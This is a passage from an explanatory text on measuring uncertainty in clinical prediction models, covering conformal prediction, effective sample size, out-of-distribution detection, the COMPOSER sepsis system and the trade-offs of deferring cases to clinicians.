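Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate intervals for every model, though they would not show them to every patient. One of their reasons for calculating them is fairness. They cite a model that predicted emergency care after the start of chemotherapy. Its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups, which the single estimates would not have shown.

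Accounting for the uncertainty can also occasionally change the decision. One man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 5% or more. The standard formula put his risk at 5.1%, but the average over his bootstrap results was 4.7%, so he would decline. A difference this small changes the decision only when the risk is close to the threshold.

A reasonable argument against showing the interval is that a single risk is hard enough to explain, and adding how uncertain it is may worry patients or reduce their trust in the doctor. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution for this reason. The same interval can also lead patients to different decisions. If the risk is 0.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably skip the biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests.

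The width of the interval can help when the doctor is able to wait or order another test, as is often the case. If 60% of the distribution for a patient's risk lies below the treatment threshold and 40% above it, more information may be worth having before anyone acts. This makes the interval more useful to the clinician, who can order the test, than to most patients. If the doctor must act now, the width adds nothing, because under decision theory the best choice then depends only on the average risk.

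### Counting similar patients

Few people have a feel for confidence intervals. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, convert the same uncertainty into a number of patients. They ask how many patients exactly like this one a researcher would have to observe directly to estimate the risk equally precisely. For a yes-or-no outcome,

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / SE²

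where p is the predicted risk and SE its standard error.

In an earlier example, a model built on 500 patients estimated a heart attack patient's risk of death at 24%, with an interval from 8% to 58%. The interval implies a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the effective sample size is 0.24 × 0.76 / 0.13², or about 11. Telling the patient that the estimate is "based on 11 patients like you" is much more sobering than saying it is "based on 500 patients". Barreñada and colleagues suggest withholding predictions with an effective sample size below 10.

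In linear regression, the effective sample size is 1 divided by the leverage. In the earlier model built on 50 patients, the 70-year-old had a leverage of 0.04, which gives an effective sample size of about 25. The 20-year-old had a leverage of 0.35 and an effective sample size of about 3.

Thomassen and colleagues tried the measure on 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom only 28 were in shock on arrival. For those 28 patients, a model that used age and shock gave effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. When they used 23,034 patients and a model with 15 inputs, 16 patients still had effective sample sizes below 30.

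The measure has two serious weaknesses. For many models it grows without limit as the predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%, and some young patients had effective sample sizes above 1,214, more than the number of patients in the whole study. It also assumes that the model is correct. When the researchers left shock out of the model, effective sample sizes rose sharply for patients in shock, because the formula now treated them like everyone else of their age. Similarly, the woman on chemotherapy would get the same effective sample size as any other 67-year-old with her readings.

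### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a new version of the invented model gives probabilities for three diagnoses (sepsis, influenza and other), and the hospital wants sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

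1. Take 99 patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developers did not use to build the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. If a patient had influenza and the model gave influenza 0.80, the score is 0.20. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
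4. For each new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

If a patient's probabilities are 0.55 for sepsis, 0.35 for influenza and 0.10 for other, the set is {sepsis, influenza}. If they are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the set is {sepsis}.

If the new patient comes from the same pool as the 99 calibration cases, the score for the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. Even a bad model reaches 90%, but its sets are so large that they are of little use.

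### What 90% coverage means

The 90% is an average over patients, and coverage can be much lower for hard cases. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 846 of 900 patients under 80 but for only 54 of 100 patients aged 80 or older. Coverage is still 90% overall, but it is 94% in the younger group and 54% in the older one. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score used above tends to produce this pattern.

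A hospital can reduce the problem by calculating a separate threshold for each group it cares about, if it has enough calibration cases in each. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops more general methods of this kind. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every patient profile without assumptions about the data. A clinician therefore can't assume that a 90% set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer for a particular patient.

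The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. The 99 patients may happen to be unusually easy cases, which makes the threshold too strict. The coverage a hospital actually gets will usually be between 83% and 95% with 99 calibration cases, and between 88% and 92% with 1,000.

Above all, the new patients must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that if the two groups were shuffled together, no one could tell from the data which patients were new. A new thermometer, a new disease or a different hospital can break this condition, and then the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the guarantee for sets calibrated at the three original hospitals would not apply at the fourth.

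### Conformal prediction in pathology

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports an influential early test of conformal prediction in medicine. The team trained a system to detect cancer on 6,951 prostate biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm and calibrated it on another 837. The system flagged a biopsy for a pathologist when the conformal set contained both "benign" and "cancer".

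| Test biopsies | Errors without conformal prediction | Errors with it | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| 179 with rare kinds of tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

Part of this improvement is inevitable, since any system makes fewer errors if it answers fewer questions. The number of remaining errors depends on how well pathologists judge the flagged biopsies. The researchers set the coverage at 99.9%, but by the rule above, a guarantee that strict needs at least 999 calibration cases of each class. They had 471 benign and 366 cancerous cases, so the 99.9% is better understood as a setting than as a proven error rate.

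Grading the cancers was much harder, and higher coverage made the predictions less specific. When coverage rose from 67% to 80%, the share of cancers that received a single, correct grade fell from 49% to 37%, and the share that received several possible grades rose from 20% to 43%.

The guarantee failed when the researchers trained the system only on images from one manufacturer's scanner and tested it on 449 slides from another's. Errors exceeded the permitted rate at every setting. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other hospitals. A statistical comparison with the calibration cases could detect the change from 49 slides with the new scanner, and from 10 and 12 slides at the other hospitals. That is quick enough to be useful, but a hospital has to run the comparison, because the prediction sets look no different when the guarantee fails.

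More recent systems have tried to deal with this weakness. One, described in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two types of lung cancer and rejects slides unlike its training data before it forms any conformal set. At 95% coverage, the number of misclassified patients fell from 14 to fewer than 4, while the system withheld an answer on about 15, or roughly 1.5 withheld answers for each error avoided. In the prostate study, the figure was about 13 for the 794 ordinary biopsies and 3.5 for the 179 with rare kinds of tissue. Much of the difference is probably because the lung study used a lower coverage target and its original model made more errors.

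*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to models built on large pretrained networks, using tissue images and gene activity from breast and lung cancers. Average coverage on four tasks was between 90% and 93%, against a target of 90%. But the prediction sets were not very informative, because they contained 2 to 2.6 labels on average, and on the two lung tasks only 1% to 3% of them contained a single label.

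The researchers stress that when the model's first choice was wrong, the set still contained the right answer 73% to 87% of the time. The figure was 76% on one task, but that task had only three possible labels, so a random second guess would have been right half the time. Better networks have not removed the basic trade-off, and experiments are needed to test whether clinicians decide better with a set of two answers than with one.

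### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. If ten models estimate one patient's risk at 11% to 13% and another's at 5% to 40%, the second prediction is less certain. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single neural network, which takes less computation. The software computes the risk many times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off.

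Both methods try to measure epistemic uncertainty, and neither guarantees an error rate. The models in an ensemble are usually trained on data from the same hospitals, so they can all make the same mistake. Ensembles also take time to run. The Stockholm system used two ensembles of 30 networks each, and a pathology system has to repeat the calculation for every small tile of a slide.

Conformal prediction can turn the output of either method into sets of possible answers with known average coverage. The choice of method affects how large the sets are. When Zhang and colleagues used it at 95% coverage, their own network gave a single answer for 31% more tiles than a network with Monte Carlo dropout did.

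### Choosing a measure

For the woman with a 12% risk, a prediction set containing both sepsis and influenza would have shown that her case was ambiguous, but none of the measures below would have reliably flagged her chemotherapy.

| Measure | Question it answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration plot, intercept and slope | Do predicted risks match observed rates? | Describes groups only, and goes out of date |
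| Expected calibration error | How large is the average gap between predicted and observed risk? | Changes with the grouping and hides the direction of errors |
| Risk interval | How much would this risk vary if the developers had sampled other patients? | Leaves out modelling choices and differences between hospitals |
| Effective sample size | How many patients like this one would give an equally precise estimate? | Assumes the model is correct, and can be huge near 0% or 100% |
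| Conformal set | Which diagnoses must stay on the list for it to contain the truth at a chosen average rate? | Can fall short in subgroups, and loses its guarantee when new patients differ from the calibration cases |
| Ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout | How much do similar models disagree about this patient? | The models can all make the same mistake |

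## Recognising patients the model was not built for

The woman on chemotherapy could have been protected by a simple rule that withholds the estimate or shows a warning when the record shows chemotherapy in the past 30 days. But developers can write such rules only for gaps they know about, and they can't foresee every kind of unusual patient. They therefore combine rules with statistical scores that compare each new patient with the development data. This statistical comparison is called out-of-distribution detection.

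### Rules that run before the model

Hard limits reject input values that are impossible or outside the tested range. The invented sepsis model could reject a patient aged 16, or a pulse of 800 typed with an extra zero. Limits take almost no computation, and the error message can show the rejected value so that the nurse can correct it. Limits miss plausible errors, such as a pulse of 80 typed for a patient whose pulse is 130, and unusual combinations of ordinary values.

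Missing-data rules set out which inputs the model needs and how old they may be. The invented model gives no estimate until the white cell count arrives. Many systems instead fill the gap with the patient's last known value or the average from the development data, so a patient nobody has examined closely looks average. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, warn that a low score produced this way can falsely reassure staff. A completeness rule catches such patients, but it doesn't check whether the values that did arrive are correct.

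For scans and photographs, an image-quality gate checks the focus, exposure and type of image before the model runs. It will stop a blurred slide, or a chest X-ray sent to a model for brain scans, but it will pass a sharp image of a disease that the development data did not include. It may also reject images with harmless flaws. For example, in the gallbladder surgery videos used in *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), smoke often drifted only across the background and did not hide the instruments that the model had to identify.

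### Scores for unfamiliar patients

Software can apply the distance and density methods to each new patient and flag anyone beyond a cut-off. A newer option uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Developers train it on the development data, so it learns the usual patterns, such as a fast pulse with a fever. It rebuilds ordinary patients' data accurately but unusual patients' data badly, and the size of the mismatch, called the reconstruction error, is the score. The developer can send a hospital the trained autoencoder without sending any patient records.

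Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning, but it can miss errors. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, tested this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. They used artificial data in which they shifted one group of cases away from the development data. The uncertainty calculated from the votes was low for most of the shifted cases that the forest got wrong.

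*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detection methods on two American databases of intensive-care records. The table gives results for three of them, using development data from the smaller database (18,180 patients). The figures are AUROCs, which here measure how well each method tells unfamiliar patients from familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar cases | Reconstruction error | Distance | The model's own confidence |
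|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Patients aged 70 or younger, when all development patients were older | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| One value multiplied by 10 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row may reflect staff's recording habits as much as differences between patients, because the inputs included how many times staff had taken each measurement. In the second row, all three methods performed about as well as guessing, although a simple age limit would have caught every patient. The most worrying result is in the last column, where an AUROC of 0.20 means that this model, a common type of neural network, was usually more confident about unfamiliar patients than about familiar ones. A newer type of network, the transformer, mostly avoided this reversal but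 was no better at detecting the change in age.

A model's confidence can also mislead when its inputs are images. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. When their surgical model labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar videos and 94% on videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed different instruments. Methods that examined the network's internal features generally did better than those that used its confidence.

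The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the harder tests, against 0.81 for the runner-up, but Gutbrod and colleagues call that result potentially misleading. The method mainly detected changes in image appearance, such as those a new scanner causes. It did much worse when the scanner and laboratory stayed the same and only the type of cell changed. The researchers had also tuned it on examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital does not have in advance.

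Azizmalayeri's Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), similarly concludes that current methods find the obvious cases but struggle with subtle shifts. The woman on chemotherapy is an example of a subtle shift.

### Unusual patients and wrong predictions

The important comparison in practice is how much more often a model is wrong about unusual patients than about typical ones. A prediction for an unusual patient can still be right, because the pattern the model learned may hold beyond the development data, and a prediction for a typical patient can be wrong if the case is ambiguous.

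Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied this in 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. They built a model to predict death within 30 days using data from four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating the process so that each hospital was the test hospital once. They used reconstruction error to sort each test hospital's patients from most to least familiar to the model. At all five hospitals, predictions tended to get worse as patients became less familiar. At one hospital, prediction error rose slowly and then jumped in the least familiar tenth of patients. The researchers found no clear cut-off between similar and dissimilar patients.

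Part of that pattern may come from the error measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a death and 0 for survival. The score rises with the death rate even if every prediction matches the patient's true risk. It would be about 0.03 for patients with a true risk of 3%, and 0.09 for those with a true risk of 10%. If the unusual patients were also sicker, their scores would be worse even if the model worked just as well for them.

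Some methods are designed to estimate the reliability of a single prediction directly. Nicora and colleagues combine two checks. The density check calculates the share of a patient's inputs that fall within borders drawn from the development data, so a patient outside the borders on one of six inputs scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The local-fit check finds the most similar patients with known outcomes and measures how often the model was right about them. A prediction counts as reliable only if it passes both checks.

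One study tested this method on a model that predicts death in hospital after admission to intensive care. The model was built using data from men only, then tested on 3,166 other patients, 2,273 of them women. The method accepted 1,424 predictions, all of which were correct, but about 73% of the roughly 1,730 predictions it labelled unreliable were also correct.

The method achieved its perfect record mostly by picking out patients whose survival was easy to predict. Of the 1,424 predictions it accepted, 1,416 were for patients who survived, and the model had identified only 31 of the 478 patients who died. The development data included no women, yet the method labelled 56% of predictions for women unreliable, only slightly more than the 53% for men.

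Local fit can hide missed cases when the outcome is rare. Suppose the invented sepsis model raised no alert for any of the 50 patients most like a new one, and 3 of them developed sepsis. The model was right for 94% of these patients but missed every case of sepsis. A developer should therefore count missed cases separately from overall accuracy.

In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) compared a model's prediction with a second estimate of the same risk. They studied the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of dying within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency, and derived the second estimate from summary statistics of the development data. They defined unreliability as the absolute difference between the two estimates, so if GRACE gives 30% and the second estimate is 15%, the unreliability is 0.15. Predictions with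 values above 0.11 were in the most unreliable 1%. In that group, GRACE ranked patients little better than "random guessing", according to *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a summary of the study.

The method needs no access to patient records, so it is practical for a hospital that has bought a model. However, in the version that Myers and colleagues calculated, the second estimate depends only on the GRACE risk, so two patients with the same GRACE risk always get the same unreliability score, even if they differ in other ways. This dependence may also explain part of the poor ranking, since any model has trouble ranking patients whose predicted risks are similar. A low unreliability score does not guarantee an accurate prediction, because both estimates can be wrong together.

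### Why most flags are false

Like sepsis alerts, flags for patients the model was not built for are mostly false when such patients are rare, even if the detector is fairly good. If there are 200 such patients among 10,000, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of them) and a specificity of 90% (it does not flag 90% of the others) would flag 160 patients correctly and 980 wrongly.

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
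|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags (14%) are correct. If the specificity were 99%, there would be 98 false flags instead of 980, and 62% of flags would be correct. But using a stricter cut-off on the same detector also lowers its sensitivity, so it would miss more than 40 of the 200 patients outside the domain. At a specialist hospital where 2,000 of the 10,000 patients were outside the domain, 67% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

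A flag is even weaker evidence that the prediction is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong about 25% of patients outside the domain and 10% of those inside. Of the 1,140 flagged patients, it is wrong about 40 of the 160 outside the domain and 98 of the 980 inside, an overall error rate of 12%. Its error rate among unflagged patients is about 10%. A clinician who rejects every flagged prediction will therefore reject about 1,000 correct ones.

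A developer should report the expected number of flags and the share that will be right, for a stated mix of patients. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC don't provide these figures on their own.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can decline to answer

COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, is the best-documented attempt to build such a check into a working hospital system. Each hour it uses 40 vital signs, laboratory results and personal details to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead. If a patient's data look too unfamiliar, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk estimate. Shashikumar and colleagues trained it on San Diego records and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital, using records from 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care.

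The check uses conformal prediction to test whether a case resembles earlier ones, instead of to produce a set of diagnoses.

1. The developers keep two reference groups of past cases, one with sepsis and one without. A case is one hour of one patient's data, compressed into a short list of numbers.
2. For a new case, the software measures how much it differs from the cases in each group, which gives a strangeness score for each group.
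3. It works out what share of the reference cases are at least as strange. If 30 of 1,000 septic cases are, the share is 3%.
4. If the share is 5% or less in both groups, the result is indeterminate. If it is higher in either group, the model goes on to calculate the risk.

Across more than 6 million hourly checks, about 20% were indeterminate in patients without sepsis, compared with about 8% in patients with it. The rates were higher in intensive care (25% to 28% without sepsis, 12% to 14% with it) than in emergency departments (14% to 16% and 7% to 10%). In a typical test group, only about 1% of septic patients had only indeterminate checks in the period around the onset of sepsis.

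With a 5% cut-off, no more than about 5% of cases from the original hospital should fail. Far more did, probably because the developers had chosen the reference cases partly for having few missing values and small prediction errors. A patient who is not unusual can therefore get an indeterminate result because the record is incomplete or the case is hard to predict.

At Emory, COMPOSER produced 86% fewer false alarms in intensive care than a plain neural network, and 78% fewer in the emergency department. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label, but COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The share of intensive-care alarms that were correct was nearly the same, at 24.3% against 23.0%. If false alarms fall by 86% and that share stays the same, true alarms must fall by about as much, so alarms were presumably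 counted differently for the two figures.

The developers admitted that it was not obvious how a user should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They suggested sorting indeterminate results by cause, so that a result caused by missing data could prompt a laboratory test.

The hospital began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before that to 1,152 from the 145 days after. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month in total, and for more than half of them said they would notify a doctor immediately.

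After the launch, 9.5% of the patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for trends, season and the mix of patients had forecast 11.4% without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives. Of the patients with sepsis, 53.4% received the full recommended package of care, against a forecast of 48.4%.

These results are encouraging but weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated reduction depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. No department worked without COMPOSER during the same months for comparison.

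The study also cannot show whether the indeterminate output helped. The risk score, nurse alert, staff training and extra attention to sepsis were introduced together, so a before-and-after comparison can measure only their combined effect. Alerts appeared when the score passed a threshold, and the study describes no separate message for an indeterminate result. It also followed only patients who had sepsis, whereas the indeterminate output is mainly meant to prevent false alarms in patients who do not. To measure the output's value, researchers would have to run the same system with and without it, ideally assigning patients or departments at random, and count missed cases and false alarms among all patients.

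The later system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* sends cases with COMPOSER scores between 0.5 and 0.75 to a language model for further review, about ten times a day. This helps with borderline scores, which are a different problem from patients the model was not built for.

### When the domain statement goes out of date

A detector that is too unreliable for single patients can still help show changes across all patients. The detector in the worked example flags 11.4% of patients, so a hospital with 1,000 visits a week should expect about 114 flags, and chance alone would rarely take the number outside 84 to 144. If the share of patients outside the domain rose from 2% to 10%, perhaps because a nearby cancer centre had closed, the hospital should expect 170 flags a week. A rise to 5% would give only 135 a week, which is within the normal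 range. Over four weeks, though, it would give 540 flags, and chance alone would rarely produce more than about 516.

Shashikumar and colleagues propose using weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate results to trigger a model update. In San Diego, the team also tracks the median of every input on a dashboard, with limits taken from the development data. A median that jumps overnight usually points to a new device, a change of units or a broken data feed, and the remedy is to repair the data rather than update the model.

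The same readings can come to mean something different, as they did for sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic. This change doesn't show up in flags or medians, only in a comparison of the model's predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model's probabilities over 4,000 visits add up to 200 cases of sepsis. If the model is still well calibrated, the actual number will usually fall between about 172 and 228, so 260 cases would be a reason to make a new calibration plot.

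This comparison can be made only once the outcomes are known, and treatment can distort it. If alerts lead to early care that prevents the outcome, fewer patients will have it than the model predicted, and a good model will seem to overestimate risk. Boussina and colleagues checked the model's sensitivity and the share of its alerts that were correct every two weeks, and had set in advance the levels that would trigger retraining. The model had not reached those levels by the time the paper was published.

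A hospital should likewise name the people responsible and set the limits before the model goes live, because it is tempting to explain away a bad month. One workable arrangement would be:

| Signal | Whom to tell first | What triggers a correction |
|---|---|---|
| An input's median leaves its limits | The team that runs the data feed | A confirmed fault; suspend the model if the input matters |
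| The flag rate leaves its limits for a week, or for four weeks combined | The clinician responsible for the model | A review of flagged patients that finds a new group, followed by a test of the model on that group |
| Observed cases fall outside the expected range | The responsible clinician and the manufacturer | The same result in the next period, or at once if the model is missing serious cases |

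The staff who use the model should hear as soon as there is good reason to doubt its output for some of their patients, even if the problem has not been fixed. The manufacturer also needs to know, because other hospitals may have the same problem and because regulators' rules limit which changes it can make without a new review. Whoever maintains the domain statement should add the date, the affected group and the interim advice to it.

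The right correction depends partly on how many patients the problem affects. In the Dutch heart-valve study, Azizmalayeri and colleagues judged that two of the hospitals could use the model unchanged and flag their few dissimilar patients. At the other three, such patients made up a substantial share, and the researchers advised adapting the model to them. If the calibration plot shows the same shift at every level of risk, a local correction may be enough. If the model ranks the new patients badly, the developers will have to retrain it with data from those patients and test it again before extending the domain statement to include them.

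## Deciding what happens to a flagged case

In the earlier example, software flagged 1,140 of 10,000 patients as possibly outside the model's domain. The developer and the hospital have to decide in advance what clinicians will see for such patients, because nobody will have time to work it out at the bedside. They can show the prediction with a warning, withhold it, pass the case to someone else or ask for better data.

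Showing the prediction with a warning keeps information that is usually right, even for flagged patients. But a busy nurse may read the 12% and skip the warning.

Withholding the prediction (abstention) stops a bad number from misleading anyone. It suits the woman on chemotherapy, whose 12% prediction has almost no evidence behind it. But clinicians also lose correct predictions, often for the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

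Deferral passes the case to a named person or process, which gives someone the job of answering. That person needs enough time and skill to do better than the model. If the rule sends the case back to the nurse who is already looking at the screen, the hospital gains nothing over plain abstention.

Asking for better data works when the problem is in the input, such as a missing blood count or a blurred photograph. It is easiest while the patient is still there. Some dermatology software shows patients whether a photograph they took at home is blurred or poorly lit, so that they can retake it before the appointment.

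### Why a block ranks above a warning

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, manufacturers should first make the design itself safe if they can, then add protective measures, and rely on information for safety last.

For the invented sepsis model, safe design would mean collecting records from chemotherapy patients and rebuilding the model to work for them. A protective measure would be blocking the software from showing an estimate when the record lists recent chemotherapy. Information for safety would be a sentence in the instructions or a message beside the score.

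The order reflects how much each control depends on people. A rebuilt model protects the woman even if nobody at the hospital knows the old one had a gap, and a block protects her as long as her record is complete. A warning protects her only if the nurse notices, understands and acts on it, even at the end of a night shift. The categories overlap somewhat, because an alarm can count as a protective measure, but it is hard to justify counting a line of text beside a score as one.

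A block is still not the right response to every flag. The standard also requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new risks, and abstention creates one. A patient whose sepsis the model would have caught may wait longer for treatment. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how often the model is wrong about the withheld cases and how often the people who take over are wrong about them.

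### Coverage and error

Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 cases, and the hospital withholds the 200 least certain predictions, which include 60 of the errors. Coverage, here the share of cases with a reported prediction, falls to 80%. The error rate among reported predictions falls from 10% to 5% (40 of 800).

A vendor might advertise the 5% error rate, but the 200 patients whose cases were withheld still need an answer. If clinicians err on 15% of them, they add 30 errors to the model's 40, and the total of 70 is better than the 100 errors made when nothing is withheld. If they err on 35%, they add 70 and the total is 110, which is worse. Withholding reduces total errors only if clinicians err on fewer than 30% of these cases, which is the model's own error rate on them (60/200).

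The table extends the example to other amounts of withholding.

| Cases withheld | Model errors on the remaining cases | Total errors if clinicians err on 15% of withheld cases | Total errors if they err on 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (10%) | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 60 (6.7%) | 75 | 95 |
| 200 | 40 (5%) | 70 | 110 |
| 400 | 20 (3.3%) | 80 | 160 |

The model errs on 40% of the 100 least certain cases, 20% of the next 100 and 10% of the 200 after that. Withholding the model's predictions for another batch helps only if its error rate on that batch is higher than the clinicians'. Clinicians who err on 15% of cases should therefore take the 200 least certain cases, and clinicians who err on 35% should take only the first 100.

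The same test is a reason not to withhold all 1,140 flagged predictions. The model was wrong about only 12% of them, so withholding them would help only if clinicians were wrong less often on the same cases.

This arithmetic compares abstention with always following the model. Where clinicians see the prediction but decide for themselves, the hospital should replace the model's error rate with the clinicians' error rate when shown the prediction.

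### Deferral in breast screening

Breast screening suits deferral because most scans are normal, and many programmes have two radiologists read each one. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system for the German programme. The software scores each scan and compares the score with two thresholds. It clears scans below the lower threshold as normal and sends the rest to a radiologist without showing its assessment. If the score is above the upper threshold and the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, the software issues a warning, which the researchers call a safety net.

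They tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans from two sites that had supplied no development data, and weighted the results to match a real screening population.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared | Scans the software correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
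| Deferral, set to clear more scans and warn less | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, set to clear fewer scans and warn more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

Software that performed worse alone than a radiologist could therefore improve the radiologist's results. The last two rows show that who benefits depends on the thresholds. The setting that finds the most cancers also recalls more healthy women and leaves radiologists more scans to read.

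The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report and every warning, right or wrong. The data also left out cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so the study can't show what the system would do with cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, which employed several of the researchers, paid for the study.

Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), a more general method that learns from past cases when to use a model's answer and when to leave the case to clinicians. According to *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, developers can train CoDoC with only the model's predictions on a set of images, the clinicians' diagnoses of the same images and the true answers. A hospital could therefore use it with a purchased model whose internal workings it could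 not inspect.

On a large British mammography dataset, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. DeepMind called the settings hypothetical because the calculation reused diagnoses that clinicians had already made. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applied the same idea to liver scarring. The model was better at recognising early scarring and radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, so each could compensate for the other's weakness. The combined system needed 74% to 92% fewer radiologist assessments.

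*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) followed 463,094 women screened for breast cancer in routine practice at 12 German sites. Radiologists could use software with the same two functions, clearing normal scans and warning about suspicious ones. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the analysis did not fully correct for.

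### What people do when a model abstains

Simulations of deferral usually take people's past decisions and assume that they would decide the same way after a model had abstained. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption with 198 members of the public, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred. A quarter of the photographs were shown alone, and the rest were shown with a statement that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

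People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered people's average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the prediction was wrong and people saw it without being told that the model had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

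A plausible explanation for the harm from showing the prediction is that the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs that people found hard. People were unsure about those photographs, so a wrong prediction could sway them more easily. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction could help few of them.

The experiment also shows why a hospital shouldn't use clinicians' average error rate in the break-even calculation. Deferred cases are generally harder than average, so clinicians will probably make more errors on them. Participants in the experiment labelled roughly 60% of the deferred images correctly, while individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the whole photograph collection correctly. The comparison is rough, because the participants and volunteers were different people and the researchers had picked images so that the model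 was right on exactly half.

Spotting distant antelope differs greatly from medical work, and Bondi and colleagues did not expect the exact pattern to carry over. A later medical experiment was less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none, so each case required three decisions.

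Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions. For the other 134, the software hid the predictions likely to mislead and showed the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the decisions for which the software would hide the model's prediction.

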